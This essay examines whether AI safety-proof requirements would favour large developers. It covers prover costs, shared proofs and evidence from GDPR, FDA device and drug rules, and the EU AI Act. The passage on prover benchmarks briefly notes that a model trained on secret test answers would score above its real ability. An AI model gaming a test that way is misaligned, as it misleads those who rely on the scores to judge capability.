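Cheaper proofs do not remove the free-rider problem. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* makes this point about widely used free software and adds that verified software often goes unused. For example, researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for secure internet connections, but few people adopted it. Programs written for OpenSSL would need rewriting to use it.

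### Proofs that do not fit together

A small developer gains most from shared proofs if it can combine them. Suppose one team has proved that a kernel keeps programs isolated from each other, and another has proved that a medical program calculates doses correctly. A start-up could combine the two and prove just the connection between them, but only if both proofs describe the computer in compatible ways.

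Shared verification tools often do not reach small developers. Galois, an American company that specialises in verification, complains in *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* that the field has dozens of incompatible mathematical descriptions of basics such as the C language and computer memory. It wants one extensible description of each major language, compilers that carry proofs, and common foundations that let proofs work across different tools. It expects AI to speed up this work.

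Shared connections between verification tools would help entrants more than incumbents, since a large company can afford to write its own. But Galois is describing a goal rather than a finished system, and some of the work it lists is difficult research. Until that work is done, a start-up might have free access to several proofs and still spend much of its budget making them fit together.

Shared tests of provers would also help small buyers, who cannot afford to try every product on their own code. Galois is developing two such projects, Metron and Praxis. Its *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* argues that no single laboratory can build all the tests the field needs. The test problems have to stay secret, because a model trained on the answers would score higher than its ability warrants. Somebody therefore has to keep paying for new problems.

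### Open and proprietary provers

An AI prover usually combines a language model that suggests proof steps with an agent program that sends them to a checker and prompts the model for corrections. Small teams can write good agent programs, but many of these run on models from the largest developers. The Numina Lean Agent, for example, uses Anthropic's Claude Code. Xu and colleagues' agent used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to solve every problem in miniF2F, a set of school competition problems, at an average cost of $0.17.

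Some strong provers have open weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them without the developer's permission. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2025, solved 88.9% of the miniF2F benchmark but only 49 of 658 problems, or about 7%, on PutnamBench, a harder set drawn from a university competition. Xu and colleagues cite a later PutnamBench result of 99.4% from Aleph, a proprietary prover.

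This comparison exaggerates the gap between open and proprietary models because DeepSeek's result is older and Aleph cost an average of $68 per problem. Kan and colleagues' test of two 2026 models is a fairer comparison. In it, the open Kimi K2.6 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 on short proofs but worse on long ones.

A small developer could use an open model for most of its proofs and rent a proprietary one for the rest. This would keep the bill low, but the companies with the strongest models would still have some power over the developer, at least until open models caught up, because one missing proof is enough to block its product. Competition between those companies limits what any one of them can charge, unless they all refuse to serve a rival.

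### Computing power and proof search

A large company can also afford more attempts at each proof. Suppose a system has 50 difficult goals, and each attempt to prove one costs $10 and has an independent 2% chance of success. On average, a developer needs 50 attempts per goal, or about $25,000 in total, which most start-ups could afford. But if the chance of success is one in 10,000, the average total rises to $5 million, and only a well-funded developer can keep trying.

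Computing power also affects speed. At one hour per attempt, those harder goals would take about 500,000 machine-hours. A company with 1,000 machines would finish in three weeks, while a start-up with ten would need almost six years. The start-up could rent 1,000 machines for three weeks if it had the money and the machines were available. ARIA's plan to let many agents search for proofs at once would make parallel search easier, which helps most when a developer can pay for many agents.

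How much large developers gain from greater computing power depends on how difficult the hardest proofs are. Xu and colleagues cite an average cost of $975 per problem for Archon, an agent that works on research-level mathematics. Numina budgets about $50 for a typical university competition problem and $1,000 for the hardest. Ordinary software proofs now cost much less, so greater computing power gives large developers little advantage on them, but it could give them a large one if proving an AI system safe required new mathematics.

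Supporters of proof requirements can reply that the free checker accepts any valid proof, whoever found it. A small developer can therefore buy proofs from the cheapest seller or offer a reward for any goal it cannot prove itself. Once somebody publishes a proof of a general fact, everyone can use it for free.

Checking in public also removes some advantages that experienced applicants had under FIPS 140. Wheeler found that the government kept its interpretations of the standard confidential, so applicants could not be sure what it required. With a free checker, a start-up can test its proof before submitting it and get the same answer as the regulator, so it does not need to submit the same product twice in the hope that one application moves faster.

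Ammann notes that anyone who relies on a proof, even a valid one, needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in front of them. A dishonest developer could prove one program safe and sell a different one. A regulator could prevent this by compiling the proved source code itself and comparing the result with the product, but it would need a reliable compiler. If the regulator paid to qualify one and let everyone use it, small developers would avoid that cost too.

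### Where sharing stops

A proof about one design may be useless for another, even if both do the same job. In the hospital pump example, the program's limit is 9.5 milligrams because the motor may deliver up to 5% too much. If an entrant copied that program but used a motor that may deliver up to 8% too much, the patient could receive 10.26 milligrams. The proof about the program's running total would still be valid, but the conclusion about the patient would be false.

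The original team could make its work easier to reuse by proving, more generally, that a limit of 10/(1 + *e*) milligrams is safe for any motor whose maximum error is *e*. The entrant could then reuse the proof with *e* = 0.08 and set its limit at about 9.25 milligrams. It would still have to show that its motor never delivers more than 8% too much. An incumbent paying for its own proof has little reason to do the extra work of generalising it, so public funders could make general results a condition of their grants.

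Neural networks would be harder to cover this way because no one has a general theorem that applies to networks with different weights. Developers could more easily share a verified program that controls what a network can do.

Shared tools can also favour incumbents unintentionally. Sponsors of the OpenSSL module paid for validation on the platforms they used, and Ferrous Systems chooses which functions to certify according to customer demand. Both policies are sensible, but they leave unusual designs until last. The same could happen with AI if a shared specification covered only language models running in data centres. A start-up with a different design might then have to write its own specification, even with free access to the shared one.

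A flaw in a shared tool can affect everyone who uses it. OpenSSL lists five flaws found in version 3.1.2 of the module since its release. One could leak information about a secret key through how long a calculation takes. The certificate remained active, and OpenSSL published ways for users to avoid each problem.

Proof checkers can have flaws too, but they are small and cheap to run, so a regulator could require two written by different teams. If each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of accepting a particular false proof, both would accept it with a probability of one in a million. A second checker would not catch a mistake in a specification that both share.

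Correcting such a mistake could hurt small developers most. Suppose a regulator finds a gap in the specification for medical advisers and cancels every proof that relies on it. A large company could sell its other products while it prepared a new proof, but a start-up with one product would have nothing to sell. For minor flaws, the regulator could allow existing products to stay on the market for, say, six months with extra monitoring. If chips enforced the rule, they would have to accept the old specification during that time, which would also let dishonest developers exploit the gap.

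## What costly approval rules did to competition in other industries

No country requires developers to prove that their AI is safe, so the effect of such a requirement on competition has to be inferred from rules in other industries. The closest comparisons seem to be Europe's privacy law, which raised the cost of selling apps and web services, and American law that stops companies selling drugs and many medical devices without approval. Economists have studied what happened to new companies when such rules became stricter or looser.

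### Apps after the GDPR

The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018. The law limits how companies can use personal data, and regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. Apps don't need approval before they go on sale, but developers have to pay for legal advice and privacy safeguards, and much of that work is the same whether an app has a hundred users or a million.

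*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when GDPR took effect. About a third of all apps left in the months around that date, and the number of new apps fell by 47%.

The loss of existing apps probably did little harm to competition, because those apps had only about 3.3% of all usage. The loss of new apps matters more, because developers find it hard to predict which apps will succeed. Before the law, about 50 of every 1,000 new apps reached 100,000 installations within four quarters. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the number of apps reaching that level fell by 40%. A period that would have produced 1,000 new apps and 50 successes before the law would have produced about 530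 new apps and 30 successes after it. If the law had discouraged only apps that would have failed, there would still have been about 50 successes.

The study's main weakness is that it has no control group, because the GDPR covers any app with users in the EU, wherever its developer is. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers left the store, but the share was between 38% and 50% for developers in six other countries, including India and Japan. Either the law affected developers everywhere or something else caused the departures.

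A 2022 response from the University of Oxford argues that Google was removing apps from its store. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to work with recent versions of Android, then carried out the first big clear-out in the store's ten-year history. More than 116,000 apps disappeared from the store in a single day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect.

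This objection is strong against the figure for departures but weaker against the figure for new apps, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clear-out did not affect. New apps may have declined because both stores were filling up. But when Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers in 2019, one in 11 said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built, and one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs. The law probably reduced entry, though perhaps by much less than 47%.

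The study counts apps rather than companies, so it doesn't show whether the largest developers gained market share.

### Websites and their suppliers

Most websites rely on outside vendors to supply advertisements, count visitors or play videos. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) measured these vendors' market shares directly. The researchers used software that posed as a user in France to visit more than 27,000 popular websites repeatedly during 2018, and they recorded which vendors each site used.

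One week after the GDPR took effect, websites had cut their connections to vendors by 15%, and the vendor market was 17% more concentrated. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and Google and Facebook gained the most share. The largest vendors could lose business and still gain share. Suppose half of all connections are to the largest vendors. If websites cut 5% of those and 25% of the rest, the total falls by 15%, but the largest vendors' share rises from 50% to 56%.

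Three quarters of the cuts happened within two days of the deadline, which makes the GDPR the likely cause. By the end of the year, both effects had disappeared overall and lasted only among advertising vendors, the group that regulators criticised most. Concentration among those vendors rose by 25% at first and was still 6% higher in December.

Johnson and colleagues are cautious about the later figures, for two reasons. Websites had been adding vendors for years, so some of the recovery may have been ordinary growth that hid a lasting effect. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have gone back to their old vendors once they saw that the law was not being enforced. A proof requirement built into chips could not go unenforced like this, so any concentration it caused might last longer.

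### Which companies spend most on compliance

Trebbi and Zhang find in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* that the smallest companies do not spend the largest share of their money on compliance, as they would if it were mostly a fixed cost. They estimated how much of each company's wage bill pays for regulatory compliance, using data on workers' occupations at American workplaces and descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. The average was 1.34% on a narrow definition of compliance work and 3.33% on a broad one.

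The share of wages spent on compliance was highest in companies with about 500 employees, 47% higher than in the smallest companies and 18% higher than in the largest. If the smallest companies spent 1% of their wages on compliance, those with 500 employees would spend 1.47% and the largest about 1.25%. In the formula F = a·C^b, *b* is therefore above 1 on average up to about 500 employees and below 1 beyond that.

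One possible explanation is that many rules exempt small companies. A company with 500 employees is too large for most exemptions but cannot spread its costs as widely as a much larger company can. If AI followed this pattern, a proof requirement that exempted small developers would burden mid-sized developers most, and they are the companies most likely to challenge the leaders.

The measure leaves out some costs that probably fall on small companies. It does not count the time owners spend filling in forms themselves, or the work of outside lawyers and accountants, though Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic cite surveys in which outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. To close the gap with the largest companies, the smallest would have to outsource about a fifth of their compliance work while the largest outsourced none.

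A more serious problem is that the data cover only companies that exist. A start-up that never opens because a rule costs too much does not appear in the average for compliance spending. The study gives little reason to think that ordinary regulation severely burdens small companies, but it cannot show how many companies a very expensive approval rule would keep out of the market.

Some safety rules also raise costs roughly in proportion to output. O'Keefe and Frazier cite estimates that quality requirements add 23% to the price of concrete for a nuclear power plant and 41% to the price of steel. A company building a plant twice as large pays about twice the added cost. Such a rule can make an industry much more expensive without giving large companies an advantage.

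### Medical devices

A proof requirement would be more like the American system for medical devices, in which many products need permission before their first sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk. The average costs in the table come from a survey of 204 companies, most of them young.

| Class | What a maker usually does before selling | Average cost |
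|---|---|---|
| I, low risk | Registers its facility | No estimate |
| II, moderate risk | Shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | $24 million |
| III, high risk | Submits clinical evidence for approval | $75 million |

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied 12 types of device, including soft contact lenses, that the FDA moved down from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. For each type, Rogers chose two similar types that stayed in their class and compared what happened to all three over the following years.

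Before the change, about one company new to the FDA entered the market for a typical device type every ten years. Afterwards, about seven did, an increase of 600% from a very low starting point. Rogers checked whether the new companies were subsidiaries of established ones by looking at a sample of 20 new makers of spinal implants. Only one was a subsidiary, and larger companies bought two of the 20 over the next 13 years.

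Companies that had spent the least time in FDA reviews increased their submissions of new devices by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced companies. Company size does not explain the difference, because large companies in the data had no more experience than small ones. Part of the burden of Class III seems to have been learning how to satisfy the FDA, which experienced companies had already done.

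This is the best evidence that expensive approval keeps entrants out. But in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Fiedler, of the Brookings Institution, doubts that the result would hold for other high-risk devices. The FDA chose these 12 types because it thought they no longer needed the strictest review, so they were not typical. Fiedler also reports that, in an earlier version of the study, the number of new devices rose by 2.3 a year for each type, but only about 30% of the increase came from new companies. The rest came from companies that had dealt with the FDA before.

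Approval can burden a pioneer more than the companies that follow it. Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School studied 30 years of FDA data and found that the first device of a new kind spent about 34% longer in review than the second. According to *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, from Smith School of Business, the extra wait used up 16% to 21% of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself. Smaller companies were less likely to be first, which fits the idea that they could not afford to wait.

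Stern also found that reviews became faster once the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device, while the novelty of the technology made little difference. So pioneers were mainly waiting for the FDA to decide what evidence to require. In AI, the first company to sell a new kind of product could face a similar wait while officials agreed on a specification, even if proving that the product met it took only a day.

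### Safety and prices after lighter review

A rule that keeps companies out may still be worthwhile if it prevents enough harm. Rogers found no consistent change in serious accidents when devices moved from Class III to Class II, though hospitalisations may have risen.

When low-risk devices such as ventilator tubing moved from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71% compared with those for similar devices. Rogers argues that makers of Class II devices could often defend themselves in court by showing that they had followed the FDA's rules, and that losing this defence in Class I gave them more reason to prevent injuries. Large companies improved safety the most, presumably because they had more money to lose in a lawsuit.

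Fiedler questions the accident data. The FDA's database began to include reports from hospitals in 1991, from distributors in 1993 and from manufacturers in 1996, and many devices changed class around this time. Comparisons with earlier years, when the database recorded few accidents of any kind, may therefore be misleading.

Rogers estimated that the price of medical procedures that used the Class I devices fell by 32%, using a language model to match devices with procedures. When human experts did the matching, the estimate was only about 13%. Prices barely changed after devices moved from Class III to Class II, even though many more companies entered.

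### Drugs and the size of companies

Drug approval is older and stricter. *Certified Safe* recounts how a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans in 1937. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug. In 1962 it also required clinical trials showing that the drug worked, and gave the FDA 180 days rather than 60 to reject an application.

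In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman reported that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law. The law may not have caused the whole decline, which had started earlier and also occurred in other countries. In 1990 Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the effects on companies of different sizes and found that small American drug companies became much less productive at research after the rules tightened. The largest companies lost less, and they gained sales because they had fewer competitors. This is close to what critics of proof requirements fear, although research was also becoming harder for other reasons during those years.

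The FDA now waives its application fee for a company's first drug if the company has fewer than 500 employees. In the 2025 financial year the full fee was about $4.3 million. That is a lot for a start-up, but it is less than half of 1% of what a typical new drug costs to develop. Olivier Wouters and colleagues estimated that cost in 2020 at $985 million, including failed drugs and the cost of capital.

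Small biotechnology companies start work on many new drugs despite the cost of approval. Investors fund the early research because the company can license the drug to a large manufacturer, or sell itself to one, before the most expensive trials begin. An AI start-up that could not afford a safety proof might do the same, in which case its invention would still reach customers but a large developer would control it.

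### When approval helps an unknown company

Daniel Carpenter and colleagues argued in 2010 that approval can also help entrants by giving customers a reason to trust an unfamiliar company. If people cannot tell good medicines from bad ones, they may stick to famous brands or buy nothing, so a credible approval process can increase demand for everyone's products.

Generic drugs are probably the best example. A 1984 law let companies sell a copy of an existing drug without repeating the original trials, as long as they showed that the copy had the same active ingredient and reached the bloodstream in the same way. Generics made up about 19% of American prescriptions in 1984 and make up about 90% today, even though few patients know who makes them.

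Trust was only one reason generics succeeded. The law also made approval far cheaper, pharmacists could often substitute a generic without asking the doctor, and insurers preferred the lower price. The system also depends on honest testing. In 1989 investigators found that some generic manufacturers had bribed FDA reviewers, and that others had submitted the brand-name drug for testing in place of their own. A proof checker can't be bribed, but a dishonest AI developer could still submit a different system from the one it planned to release.

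Under the GDPR, customers had no such assurance. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have kept large vendors partly because these seemed less likely to get them into legal trouble. A website could not easily check whether a small vendor handled data lawfully, so relying on size made sense. If small vendors could have supplied a proof that anyone could check, websites would have had less reason to prefer a large vendor such as Google. The law also created business for new kinds of company, and websites' use of vendors that sold privacy tools more than doubled.

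The evidence from medical devices is less favorable to this argument. If unknown companies had relied on FDA clearance to win customers, fewer of them should have entered after devices moved to Class I and no longer needed clearance. Rogers found that the number of new companies filing patents rose by 72%. But hospitals could judge these simple products for themselves. An AI system that gives medical advice would be much harder for customers to judge, so approval might be worth more to a start-up selling one.

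### Early estimates for the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the closest thing to an approval rule that already covers AI. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs. These two figures have opposite implications for competition. The table shows what each would mean if it applied to developers of every size.

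| Development budget | A fixed €400,000 | A fixed 17% |
|---|---|---|
| €2.4 million | 17% of the budget | €400,000 |
| €10 million | 4% of the budget | €1.7 million |
| €1 billion | 0.04% of the budget | €170 million |

The fixed bill corresponds to *b* = 0 in the formula, and the 17% to *b* = 1.

Both figures are projections, and people have disputed them from the start. Marino and Lane trace the 17% to a 2021 study that Moritz Laurer and colleagues did for the European Commission. That year the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the same research to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years, and that a small business with one high-risk system could pay €400,000. Laurer and two co-authors replied that the 17% applied only to companies with no quality controls of their own, and only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5% to 15% of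 the total. Much of the €400,000 was for setting up a quality management system, which many companies already have.

Data on what companies actually spend to comply could settle the argument, but the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI, so companies have not yet had to pay the full cost.

The projections also assume that companies will comply with the law, but Yew and colleagues expect many to look for a way around it. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, for example, seed companies used radiation and chemicals to produce similar crops that the rules did not cover. An AI company might have a person sign off on each of a model's decisions and then argue that the system was not autonomous enough for the Act to apply. Large companies can hire better lawyers to find such gaps, so a rule with many exceptions may favour them even if the official cost of compliance is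 low.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

A safety proof and a clinical trial would both come before the first sale, but the proof might cost far less. When a device moved from Class III to Class II, the average cost of satisfying the FDA fell by $51 million. At late-2026 prices, a proof for a verified program that limits what an AI system can do might cost a few hundred thousand dollars, less than a hundredth of that saving. If that were the whole cost, the device study would give little reason to expect a large effect on market entry.

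The comparison with other industries is closer for products such as an AI medical adviser, whose world model would depend on studies of patients. Those studies could cost as much as a medical device trial, even if the proof became cheap.

The rules for generic drugs suggest a way to share this cost. The 1984 law let later companies rely on the original manufacturer's trials, but they generally had to wait five years before applying to sell a copy of a new drug. A regulator could treat world models similarly. The first company to study how patients use a medical adviser would have exclusive use of the results for a few years, after which any developer could build a proof on them. A shorter period would help entrants sooner but give companies less reason to pay for the study.

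Experience with the regulator should matter less for proofs than it did for devices. Device companies learn what the FDA wants partly by going through reviews, but an AI start-up could use the public checker to find out whether its proof is valid. If officials judge specifications and world models case by case, however, companies that have dealt with them before will again find it easier to get approval. Stern's results suggest that publishing clear criteria in advance would help most.

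Training costs had already kept most companies out of frontier AI before anyone proposed a proof requirement, so a shortage of competitors after such a rule took effect would not show that the rule had caused it. Large airliners pose the same problem. Boeing and Airbus build nearly all of them, and every new design needs official certification, but developing one also costs many billions of dollars, so nobody can tell how much certification contributed to the small number of manufacturers.

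Smaller AI products are more like apps: they are cheap to build, many companies try, and few can predict which will succeed. If a proof requirement covered them, the main harm would probably be products that never appeared, as Janßen and colleagues argue for apps. Even a modest cost could keep products from appearing, because a developer that expects most of its products to fail will not pay for a proof of each one.

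Rogers's results also suggest that the right time to relax approval depends on the age of the technology. Devices that moved from Class III to Class II after less than about 30 years of use tended to have a larger share of serious accidents afterwards, while older devices tended to have a smaller share. The FDA and the manufacturers had had time to learn how the older devices failed. The design behind today's language models dates from 2017, and developers are still finding new ways that these models fail.
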